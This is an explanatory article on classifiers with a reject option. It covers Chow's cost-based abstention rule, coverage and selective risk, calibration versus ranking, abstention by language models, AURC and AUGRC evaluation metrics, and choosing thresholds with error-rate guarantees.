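# Classifiers that can say "I don't know": how abstention works, how it is scored and trained, and when handing over to a human is safe

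## What it means for a classifier to abstain

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam for emails, tumour and no tumour for scans, or the ten digits for handwritten marks. Most classifiers return a category for every input, even when they do little better than guessing. A classifier with a reject option gives no answer when its answer would probably be wrong, and the case stays open or goes to a person, a slower program or a second scan. This is usually called abstention, though engineers often call it "rejection". The idea began with character-reading machines in the 1950s. It is now important for language models, which can produce a fluent but false answer when "I don't know" would have been better.

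A program that reads handwritten digits may be given a 4 whose open top has smudged nearly shut, so that it could pass for a 9. The program computes a raw score for each of the ten digits. A standard last step, the softmax, turns these scores into shares that add up to one by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. With raw scores of 4.0 for "4", 3.86 for "9" and about −0.9 for each of the other eight digits, the shares are 52% for "4", 45% for "9" and 3% for the rest combined. The program reports only the digit with the largest share, so its user sees the same "4" as for a crisp 4 with a share of 99.9%.

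The classifier always picks a digit because of how people set the task, not because the arithmetic requires it. Every training image carries one of ten labels, and a test checks only whether the predicted label is correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), treats this habit of always predicting as the problem to solve. A reject option adds a third outcome, the withheld answer, to right and wrong. The drawback is that abstaining can discard a correct answer, as it would if the writer of the smudged digit did mean a 4.

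In *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, Dalitz credits C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, with introducing the reject option. The founding paper is Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). One use Chow had in mind was reading numerals in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, a separate channel for each possible character scored the signal, and the system chose the character with the best score. Worn print and electrical noise could make two channels' scores nearly equal, so Chow added a "rejection channel" for ambiguous signals. Chow remarked that registering a four as an asterisk may be a less serious error than registering it as a nine.

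In a second paper, from 1970, Chow described a reject as a withheld decision that sends the pattern to exceptional handling, "such as rescan or manual inspection", and noted that some rejected patterns would have been read correctly. Chow also derived the best possible rule, which rejects a pattern when the probability of the most likely character is below a threshold.

### The parts of a selective predictor

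A predictor paired with a rule that decides which of its answers to give is now called a selective predictor. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write it as a pair (f, g), where f is the ordinary classifier and g returns 1 to release the answer f(x) for an input x, or 0 to withhold it.

In practice, g usually consists of a confidence score and a threshold below which the system abstains. The confidence score is a number meant to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, and the largest softmax share is a common choice. The smudged 4 has a confidence score of 0.52, so the system abstains if the threshold is 0.9 and answers if it is 0.5.

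Two quantities describe how such a system behaves:

- Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers. In symbols it is E[g(x)], the average of g over all inputs.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the answers given: E[ℓ·g(x)] divided by coverage, where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose the digit reader processes 1,000 digits and, answering all of them, gets 50 wrong. A threshold now withholds 100 answers, of which 41 would have been wrong. The machine gives 900 answers with 9 errors. Coverage has dropped from 100% to 90%, and the error rate from 5% to 1%. The bill for this is 59 correct readings that somebody must now redo by hand. Neither number means much without the other, since a machine that answers one perfectly crisp digit a day and ignores the rest will have a selective risk near zero. (Plotting the two against each other as the threshold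 moves gives the risk-coverage curve.)

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three places to put the rule g. It can be a filter before the classifier that uses only the input, a check after the classifier that uses the classifier's own confidence, or part of a single model that has "reject" as an extra output and learns to classify and abstain together. A filter is easy to add to an existing system, but it doesn't take into account where the classifier tends to go wrong. Joint training can fit the classifier and the rule to each other, but it requires an algorithm designed for the purpose.

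### Calibrated confidence can be useless for abstaining

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct, of those with confidence 0.6, 60% are correct, and so on.

A calibrated classifier is not necessarily good at abstaining. Suppose a digit reader gets 80% of its digits right and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every one, crisp or smudged. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reflects only its average accuracy, so no threshold can separate the digits it is likely to misread from the rest. If the threshold is 0.8 or lower, the reader answers every time and gets one digit in five wrong, and if the threshold is higher, it never answers.

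Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay put. Model A, which has a flat score of this kind, is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. B is badly calibrated because its confidence is 40 points too low when it is right and 40 points too high when it is wrong. But if B abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, it answers 40% of the time and makes no errors, while each of A's answers carries a 5% risk of error.

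B has ranking, which A lacks. Galil and colleagues define ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Abstention depends on ranking, and changing the scale of the scores does not improve ranking. If an adjustment lowers every score but keeps them in the same order, the least confident tenth of the digits stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that order-preserving calibration therefore does little for abstention.

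The evidence is more mixed for temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that divides all the raw scores by one constant. Galil and colleagues found that it mostly improved ranking in a large collection of image classifiers, whereas Rabanser and Papernot found better calibration without better ranking. Both results are possible because, with more than two classes, the division can change which of two inputs has the higher top share, but this won't necessarily improve the ranking.

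Calibration can also hide differences in risk among answers with the same confidence score. Suppose half the answers scored 0.8 are for crisp digits and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are for smudged digits and are right 65% of the time. Together they are right 80% of the time, so the classifier looks well calibrated at that score, though its answers for smudged digits are far riskier. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) addresses this problem and proposes reordering predictions by the risk that remains after calibration. An operator still needs calibrated scores to read a threshold as a probability and weigh it against the consequences of an error.

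### Ambiguity and novelty

The smudged 4 is hard to classify because the image fits two digits. A letter K given to the same machine is hard because it fits no digit and looks like nothing in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues use "ambiguity rejection" for abstaining in cases like the smudged 4 and "novelty rejection" for abstaining in cases like the K.

Ambiguity often comes from real overlap between classes. Two people can make the same strokes, one meaning a 4 and the other a 9. The image then does not show which digit was meant, and more training data would not change that. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity cases where the model is too simple, such as a straight dividing line where the true boundary curves. More data will not fix that either, although a more flexible model might. Ruggieri and Pugnana define ambiguity more narrowly, as randomness in the data itself.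 They treat a badly chosen model as a lack of knowledge, which better modelling can reduce.

An input can be novel because no training set covers everything, a sensor breaks, an attacker crafts a misleading input, or the world changes after the data is collected. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds its prediction when a patient is younger than the patients in its training data. The system may have a definite prediction for such a patient, but there is no reason to trust it.

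A score that detects ambiguity can miss novelty. The softmax shares reveal that the smudged digit is ambiguous because they split between "4" and "9". But the shares must add up to one even when the input fits none of the classes. Suppose the K gets a raw score of 0.5 for "4" and −3 for each of the other nine digits. That 0.5 is far below the smudged digit's 4.0, yet the softmax turns it into a 79% share for "4", which is higher than the share the smudged 4 received.

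Hendrickx and colleagues trace this to what different models learn. Many classifiers learn only the boundary between classes, which helps with inputs near the boundary but doesn't measure how unusual an input is. Methods that learn where the training data lie flag the K but accept the smudge, since plenty of training digits look roughly like it. A model of the full joint distribution of images and labels could in principle catch both, but estimating that distribution for inputs with many features requires very large training sets or strong assumptions.

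### Refusals, hedges, questions and "other"

A language model writes text instead of choosing one of ten digits, but the same terms apply wherever someone can mark its answers right or wrong. Language models also withhold answers for reasons unrelated to error. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals over possible harm, expressions of uncertainty, and replies that set out several views without choosing one.

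*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each of the survey's three causes of abstention. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" has no answer because the book is invented. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock conflicts with the model's rules about harm.

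Research on classifiers uses "abstain" more narrowly, to mean declining because the answer would probably be wrong. This excludes the lock-picking case, where the model may be able to write an accurate tutorial and would still have its reason to decline if every step were guaranteed to be correct. The same test can distinguish other policy refusals from abstentions. If an evaluator counts the two together, a model that refuses dangerous requests more often will look more careful about facts. In the two small models that Itai and colleagues examined, the patterns of activity behind the three kinds of withholding partly overlapped.

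Hedged replies are harder to classify. "Probably a 4, though it could be a 9" still commits to an answer that can be scored. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Under the narrower meaning of abstention, any reply that proposes an answer counts as an answer, even if it is heavily hedged. Otherwise, a system could receive credit for a hedged guess when it was right and have it treated as an abstention when it was wrong.

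When a system asks for clarification, as in "Which Casino Royale do you mean?", it withholds an answer for now and tries to get the missing information, much as a digit reader might request a second scan. It can do either part well and the other badly. For this reason, *Abstain-R1* (2026), which presents a small language model trained to abstain on unanswerable questions, rewards the model separately for abstaining and for the correctness of the clarification that follows.

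Choosing an "other" category resembles abstaining, but it makes a claim about the input. If a digit reader has an eleventh class for "not a digit", choosing that class is correct for the letter K and an ordinary classification error for a smudged 4. Abstaining on the smudged 4 makes no claim about what the writer meant. A system may need both outputs, because it can also be uncertain whether a mark is a digit at all.

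The same reasoning applies to questions that have no true answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes grading instructions with an example question that assumes leopards have wings. Under those instructions, the reply "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention because it challenges the assumption. On the narrower meaning, it is a correct answer, because it asserts something that could have been false.

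A model that answers the question about the invented novel with "I don't know who wrote it" is abstaining, while one that answers "No such novel exists" is making a claim. If the model says this about an obscure but real book, a grader should count it as a mistake. In the film question, a reply that gives the release date of each film called Casino Royale withholds nothing, even though it doesn't settle which one the user meant. Under Wen and colleagues' broader definition, such a reply could still count as abstention, so two evaluations can report different abstention rates for the same replies.

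## When abstaining is worth it

Suppose a bank reads cheques by machine. Correcting a misread digit costs the bank £5, and having a clerk look when the machine abstains costs £1. If we scale these costs so that an error costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, abstaining costs d = 0.2.

Let p be the probability that the classifier's top answer is right. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, so the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. Abstaining always has a loss of d. Answering therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than 1 − d, and the two choices are equal when p = 1 − d. Chow's rule is to answer if p is at least 1 − d and abstain otherwise. The rule considers only the top answer because every other digit is more likely to be wrong. The total loss is a sum over inputs, so minimizing the expected loss on each input also minimizes the expected total.

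With d = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and three inputs come out as follows:

- At p = 0.95, answering costs 0.05 on average, so the machine answers.
- At p = 0.80, answering costs 0.20, the same as abstaining. The rule as stated answers, but nothing is lost either way.
- At p = 0.55, answering costs 0.45, so the machine abstains.

Answering all three would give an average loss of 0.70, and following the rule gives 0.45. The smudged 4, with its 52% share, also goes to the clerk.

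If the penalty for abstaining, d, is high enough, a classifier should always answer. With ten digits, the top probability is never below 0.1, so the classifier should always answer when d is above 0.9. With two categories, the limit is 0.5.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. If the threshold d falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the newly rejected inputs are those with a 19% to 20% chance of error. Rejecting 100 of them prevents 19 to 20 errors on average. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without checking any answers, as long as the probabilities are correct. Abstention also has diminishing returns, because the riskiest inputs are rejected first and each further rejection prevents less error than the one before.

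### The same rule in points

Tests usually score answers in points. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is higher than the zero earned by abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the break-even confidence t.

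The two formulations differ only in their units. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less. Dividing both differences by 1 + L gives a loss of 1 for an error and d = 1/(1 + L) for abstaining, so t = 1 − d. A penalty of 4 points therefore corresponds to d = 0.2.

| Error penalty L | Break-even confidence t | Matching abstention cost d | p = 0.95 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.55 |
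|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | answer | answer | answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | answer | answer | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | answer | answer | abstain |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | answer | either | abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | answer | abstain | abstain |

With L = 0, any guess that has some chance of being right beats abstaining, which is why tests that count only correct answers reward guessing. With L = 1, answering is still slightly better than abstaining for the smudged 4, since it earns 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 points on average. Raising the break-even confidence to 99% requires a much heavier penalty, L = 99.

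### When one error is worse than another

So far every error has carried the same penalty, but a program that reads scans can make two very different errors, missing a tumour or raising a false alarm. Let q be the probability that a scan shows a tumour. If the penalty is 1 for either error and 0.2 for abstaining, the program should report "no tumour" when q is at most 0.2, report "tumour" when q is at least 0.8, and abstain in between. This abstention range is symmetric around 0.5.

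Now suppose that the penalty for a missed tumour is 10, while the penalty for a false alarm is still 1. Reporting "no tumour" has an expected penalty of 10q, which is below the 0.2 penalty for abstaining only if q is below 0.02. The expected penalty for reporting "tumour" is still 1 − q, so the abstention zone now runs from 2% to 80%. A program that had to answer every time would switch from "no tumour" to "tumour" at about 9%, where 10q equals 1 − q. The abstention zone extends 7 points below that point and 71 points above it.

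A single confidence threshold cannot reproduce this zone. When the program assigns a 97% probability to there being no tumour, answering has an expected loss of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, so it should abstain. When it assigns an 81% probability to there being one, the expected loss is only 0.19, so it should answer. The program should compare d with the expected loss of the best available answer, called the conditional risk. This equals 1 − p only when all errors have the same loss.

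Abstaining can also cost more for some patients than for others. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Dietterich (2021), uses a cost table with a separate abstention cost for each true category. For example, if a second reading delays treatment, abstaining might cost 1 for a patient with a tumour and 0.2 for a patient without one. The lower threshold then rises only slightly, from 2% to 2.2%, but the upper one drops from 80% to 44%, because waiting is now a poor choice for a patient who probably has a tumour.

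With two categories, an engineer who distrusts the program's probabilities can try every pair of thresholds on labelled examples and keep the pair with the lowest total penalty. Dietterich listed the same task as an open problem for many categories with unequal penalties. A program that reads the ten digits, for example, can make ninety different misreadings, each with its own penalty. True probabilities would remove the difficulty, because the program could calculate the expected penalty for each answer and for abstaining, then choose the option with the lowest.

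### Setting a limit instead of a price

Many organisations can't put a number on d. A hospital would struggle to express an hour of a radiologist's time as a fraction of a missed tumour. Two other formulations avoid the question:

- The bounded-improvement model sets a cap on selective risk and looks for the highest coverage within it. It suits a bank that has promised its customers a certain error rate.
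- The bounded-abstention model sets a floor on coverage and looks for the lowest selective risk. It suits a clinic whose staff can re-read only one scan in ten.

Both models still require weighing different kinds of error against each other. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on two-class problems, points out that the bounded-abstention model still needs a penalty for each kind of misclassification.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that these three problems share the same class of optimal strategies. They credit Pietraszek with proposing the two models without an abstention cost in 2005, for two categories, and they extend both to any number of categories.

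The proof first shows that the Bayes classifier, which gives the answer with the lowest expected loss on every input, is optimal in every formulation. If we replace the classifier in any optimal pair of classifier and release rule with the Bayes classifier, coverage stays the same because it depends only on the release rule. Selective risk can't go up, because no released answer has a higher expected loss than before. The new pair is therefore also optimal, and only the release rule remains to be found.

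Franc and colleagues derive that rule with integrals, but swapping two answers is a simpler way to see why it works. Suppose a rule releases an answer with a 20% chance of error and withholds one with a 6% chance. Swapping them lowers the risk without changing coverage, so the original rule was not optimal. The best rule must therefore release answers in order of conditional risk, safest first, up to some stopping point. Under a coverage floor, it stops when it has released enough answers. Under a risk cap, it stops when the average risk of the released answers reaches the cap. Under Chow's rule, it stops when the conditional risk reaches d. If many inputs tie at the stopping point, the rule may have to release a random fraction of them.

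A batch of 1,000 digits, with all errors equally costly, makes the match concrete:

| Condition | Digits | Chance of error for each | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Slightly worn | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| Worn | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Smudged | 100 | 45% | 45 |

Suppose the bank caps the error rate at 4%. The machine can answer all the crisp and slightly worn digits and a random half of the worn ones, giving 32 expected errors in 800 answers, or exactly 4%. A bank that required at least 80% coverage would get the same policy. A bank that set d = 0.2 could also choose it, because answering a worn digit would then be as good as abstaining.

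The machine in this example can give some answers that have a 20% chance of being wrong and still keep its overall error rate to 4%, because the cap applies to the average and safer answers offset riskier ones. Dietterich's slides describe a rule that rejects every answer whose own probability of being right is below a target accuracy. This rule is stricter than necessary if the target is meant for the average. Here it would release only the crisp digits, which would lower the error rate to 1% but also reduce coverage from 80% to 60%.

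The match between the three settings also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the next batch has 300 crisp digits, 100 slightly worn, 400 worn and 200 smudged. Holding coverage at 80% now raises the error rate to 11%. Holding the error rate at 4% cuts coverage to about 44%. Holding d at 0.2 keeps the threshold where it was and lets both coverage and the error rate change. An organisation's choice of formulation therefore determines whether coverage, the error rate or both change when the inputs get harder.

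### When the premises fail

Chow's derivation assumes that the costs and true probabilities are known, and that the cost of each abstention stays the same however many cases the machine rejects. Real systems seldom meet all three assumptions.

A rough idea of d settles most cases. If the bank knows only that d is between 0.1 and 0.3, the machine should answer whenever p is above 0.9 and abstain whenever p is below 0.7. A wrong guess within that range also does little harm. A bank that uses 0.1 when the true cost is 0.2 will wrongly withhold answers with a 10% to 20% chance of error, losing at most 0.1 on each. Errors in the relative cost of mistakes do more harm. If a missed tumour costs 100 instead of 10, the threshold for reporting "no tumour" drops from 2% to 0.2%. The order of the cases changes as well, so a risk cap or a coverage floor cannot make up for not knowing this cost.

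The rule can leave its user worse off when the classifier's probabilities are wrong. If a digit reader assigns a probability of 0.85 to answers that are right only 60% of the time, a bank with d = 0.2 will release them at an expected cost of 0.4, twice the cost of abstaining. Franc and colleagues prove that resetting the threshold fixes this as long as the scores still rank the inputs by conditional risk. They also show that the best release rule has the same form for any fixed classifier, including a mediocre one.

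Dietterich resets the threshold using labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on. He sorts them by score and chooses the lowest threshold above which enough of the answers are right. In an unpublished experiment on pen-written digits, he applied a threshold of 0.87 to the top score of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest rejected 33.4% of the test digits and was right on 99.87% of the rest. Because he set the threshold by counting errors on the labelled examples, the 0.87 did not have to be a true probability.

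No threshold can fix a confidence score that ranks examples in the wrong order. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error*, a summary of work by Franc and Prusa, compares confidence scores on two artificial problems with five categories each. The classifier's largest raw score worked reasonably well when each category's examples formed a round cloud, but failed completely when the clouds were stretched.

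The assumption that abstaining has a constant cost fails wherever people have limited time. In the first batch of 1,000 digits, the clerk might be able to check 150 at a cost of 0.1 each before overtime raises the cost to 0.3. A machine that uses d = 0.1 throughout would still withhold all 300 worn and smudged digits. The last 150 of these would cost 45 in overtime and prevent only 30 errors. The bank would do better to withhold only the 100 smudged digits and 50 of the worn ones.

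The riskiest digits still go to the clerk first. But the threshold should now be set where the cost of one more abstention equals the error it prevents, and the right choice for a digit depends on what else is in the batch. If overtime is impossible, a coverage floor of 85% gives the same answer directly. If there is a large fixed cost, such as hiring the clerk, the bank has to compare the best total result it can get with a clerk to the 97 errors it would expect without one.

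Handing over the least confident predictions first can be the wrong order if abstaining helps more with some inputs than with others. A smudged digit that the machine can't identify as a 4 or a 9 may be just as unclear to the clerk, so the bank would pay for a review and still get a guess. In that case, the clerk's time is better spent on a worn digit that the machine has an 80% chance of reading correctly but that a person can read at a glance.

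## Measuring a system that answers only some questions

A single pair of coverage and selective risk values describes a system at only one threshold. The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage the system can reach.

Drawing the curve requires only a set of cases with known answers. Suppose a digit reader has classified ten test digits and an engineer sorts them by confidence. The engineer starts with a threshold so high that the reader gives only its most confident answer, then lowers the threshold so that it answers one more digit at a time. The last digit it answers is the smudged 4, which its writer meant as a 9.

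| Threshold | Newest answer | Answers given | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.93 | wrong | 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.84 | right | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.77 | right | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
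| 0.58 | right | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The curve rises overall but not steadily. The error at the fourth step raises the risk from 0% to 25%, and the next three right answers lower it to 14%. On these figures, running the reader at 70% coverage is better than at 40%, because it answers more digits and gets a smaller share of them wrong. But the left end of any such curve is based on only a few answers, so a single error there can change the risk a lot.

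### The area under the curve

To compare many systems, researchers often reduce each risk-coverage curve to one number, the area under the curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes AURC as the plain average of the selective risks at each step. For the ten digits, this average is 0.153.

To interpret that number, we need to compare it with what better and worse rankings of the same answers would have scored. If the confidence scores were random, any group of answers would contain 30% errors on average, so the expected AURC would be 0.30, the same as the reader's overall error rate. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, so the risk would be zero for the first seven steps and then rise to 12.5%, 22% and 30%, giving an AURC of 0.065. Even a perfect ranking doesn't bring the area to zero, because the errors are included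 as coverage approaches 100%.

A weak classifier can therefore have a high AURC however well it ranks its answers, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out. A reader that misreads six digits in ten and ranks them perfectly has an AURC of 0.262, worse than the 0.153 above. To isolate the ranking, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a normalised version:

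(AURC − perfect AURC) / (random AURC − perfect AURC)

Zero is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than chance. The ten digits score 0.38.

Published AURC values also depend on how researchers compute the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range covered, which starts at one case rather than zero. For the ten digits, this gives 0.154, or 0.138 without the division. The gap shrinks as the test set grows, but AURC values from two papers are comparable only if they were computed the same way.

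### Two models that a single score cannot compare

A language model that has learned to say "I don't know" usually has one fixed habit of answering and no threshold to move. It gives a single point instead of a curve, and evaluators tend to sum it up in a single score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show what can go wrong with an imaginary pair of models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. On 10,000 questions the counts are as follows:

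| | Model answering 5% | Model answering 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |
| Abstentions | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Right answers, share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Selective risk | 1% | 10% |

The 80% model has much higher accuracy but also gives many more wrong answers. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as an error, while the share of wrong answers counts it as a success. Some studies subtract the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, which places an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a wrong one. On that score, the 80% model wins by 64 points to 4.9.

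None of this shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain. The 80% model could halve its wrong answers, from 8% of all questions to 4%, by tossing a coin before each answer and abstaining on tails. It would also lose half its right answers, and each remaining answer would still have a 10% chance of being wrong. Picking 50 of its answers at random would leave about 5 wrong ones, as few as the 5% model gives. A fall in the share of questions answered wrongly can therefore mean only that a model is answering fewer questions.

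Selective risk doesn't improve when a model abstains at random, but it leaves out how many questions went unanswered. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at matched coverage. The evaluator sorts the 80% model's answers by confidence, keeps the top 500, and counts the errors. If there are 5 or fewer, that model is at least as reliable as the 5% model on the same number of answers, and it can give thousands more if needed. If there are 30, the 5% model is the better choice for a user who needs only a few very safe answers. This test is possible because the 80% model has a confidence score, and it can't be used to compare two models whose answer rates are fixed and different.

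At the same coverage, one system can have a lower risk than another because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold or because it gets more questions right. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 20 answers, of which 15 are wrong. That leaves 15 errors in 80 answers, or 19%. Now suppose a training method also withholds 20 answers, 15 of them originally wrong, but has taught the model to get 5 more of the remaining questions right. That leaves 10 errors in 80, or 12.5%, although the method was no better at choosing what to withhold. Zhang and colleagues use a formula to separate the two effects when they compare abstention training with thresholds. Without such a step, an evaluator can mistake an improvement in the model's answers for an improvement in choosing which ones to withhold.

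### Objections to AURC

AURC avoids the problem of unequal coverage by averaging over all coverage levels. But in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that a summary score should improve whenever either the classifier's accuracy or its ranking improves and the other stays the same, and AURC doesn't always do so.

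This is because a confident error stays in the count at every later step. With ten cases ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC, and an error in last place adds 0.01. Moving an error from first place to second lowers the AURC by 0.1, but moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. The table shows this effect for three made-up digit readers. The ranking column uses Galil and colleagues' measure, on which 0.50 is no better than chance, and the last column shows Traub and colleagues' proposed replacement for the AURC.

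| Reader | Places of the errors | Accuracy | Ranking | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| Y | 5, 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| Z | 4, 5, 7 | 70% | 0.48 | 0.242 | 0.17 |

X and Y are equally accurate and rank equally well, yet X's AURC is twice Y's. Z is less accurate than X and ranks slightly worse, but it has a lower AURC, which counts as better.

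Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were made with very high confidence. The photographs in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may amplify labelling mistakes.

Their replacement is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It swaps selective risk for the number of wrong answers given as a share of all cases, including those withheld, and averages that over every coverage. In the ten-case example, moving an error by one place now changes the score by 0.01 wherever it happens. For large test sets the score depends only on accuracy and ranking:

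AUGRC = (1 − ranking) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

A system can lower the share of wrong answers among all cases by abstaining at random. That is not a problem here, because the share is averaged over the same coverages for every system, so abstaining more gains nothing.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching the metric from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. This result doesn't show which ranking is right. A user who wants only the few safest answers has good reason to care a lot about an error in the most confident one. At 20% coverage, reader X gets half its answers wrong and Y gets none wrong, but at 60% coverage X gets 17% wrong and Y gets 33% wrong. Their curves cross, and an average over all coverages doesn't show this.

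In their usual form, both areas also count every error equally. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *UtilityBench* that this gives a wrong drug dose no more weight than a mistake in a practice algebra problem. They had language models judge which of 15,000 questions would have the worst consequences if answered wrongly, turned the judgements into a penalty for each question, and measured the area under a curve of average points instead of risk. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but scored slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735), largely because it more often answered questions it should have declined. This main comparison recorded only whether each model answered or declined, so it shows little about how well the models rank their answers. Traub and colleagues' score can also use unequal penalties if someone supplies them.

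No single measure has become standard. Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for comparing methods in general, and selective risk at a chosen coverage for a system about to be deployed. AURC remains common, often alongside other figures. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, reports it with the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. For a buyer who knows roughly how many cases the staff can handle, the most useful number is the risk at the corresponding coverage, and the full curve shows how much that risk would change if the estimate were off.

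### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A curve describes the test cases, but an operator wants to know the error rate on future cases. Suppose a bank will accept at most 5% errors and has 1,000 labelled digits that the digit reader did not train on. If the bank sets the threshold by counting errors on those digits, as Dietterich did, it tends to pick one that did well on them partly by luck, so the true error rate may be higher.

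A safer procedure replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one:

1. Fix a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each candidate, count the answers the reader would give on the held-out digits and the errors among them.
3. Compute the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. If no candidate passes, report that the target is out of reach.

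Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If a candidate makes w errors in m answers, the bound is the error rate b at which w or fewer errors would have only a small probability, such as 1%. With no errors in 100 answers, (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01 gives b = 4.5%. Each extra candidate adds another chance that one looks good by luck, so with five candidates and a total allowance of 5%, each gets 1%.

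| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 20 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.70 | 850 | 34 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.60 | 930 | 56 | 6.0% | 8.1% |

If the bank only counted errors, it would choose 0.70. Using the bound, it chooses 0.80 and gives up 10 points of coverage in exchange for the guarantee. More labelled digits would tighten the bounds and let the bank recover some of that coverage. If the confidence scores rank the answers badly, coverage falls but the guarantee still holds.

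Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. Their algorithm halves the range of candidate thresholds at each step instead of testing every one. With about 25,000 labelled images, it needs only 15 bounds, and it divides the allowed chance of failure among them. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and counted an answer as right if the true category was among the network's top five guesses. For a target of 2% errors with 99.9% certainty, the better of two networks answered 59% of fresh test images and got 1.9% of those answers wrong. When only the top guess counted, the same target cut coverage to 26%. The procedure has changed little since, though the networks are long out of date.

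Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used it for language models in *COIN*, and Dong and Shinnou (2026) set out a similar version in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Dong and Shinnou have a model answer each held-out question ten times and measure how much the answers disagree in meaning, counting little disagreement as high confidence. They mark the model's answer right or wrong, bound the error rate at each threshold and keep the loosest threshold that passes.

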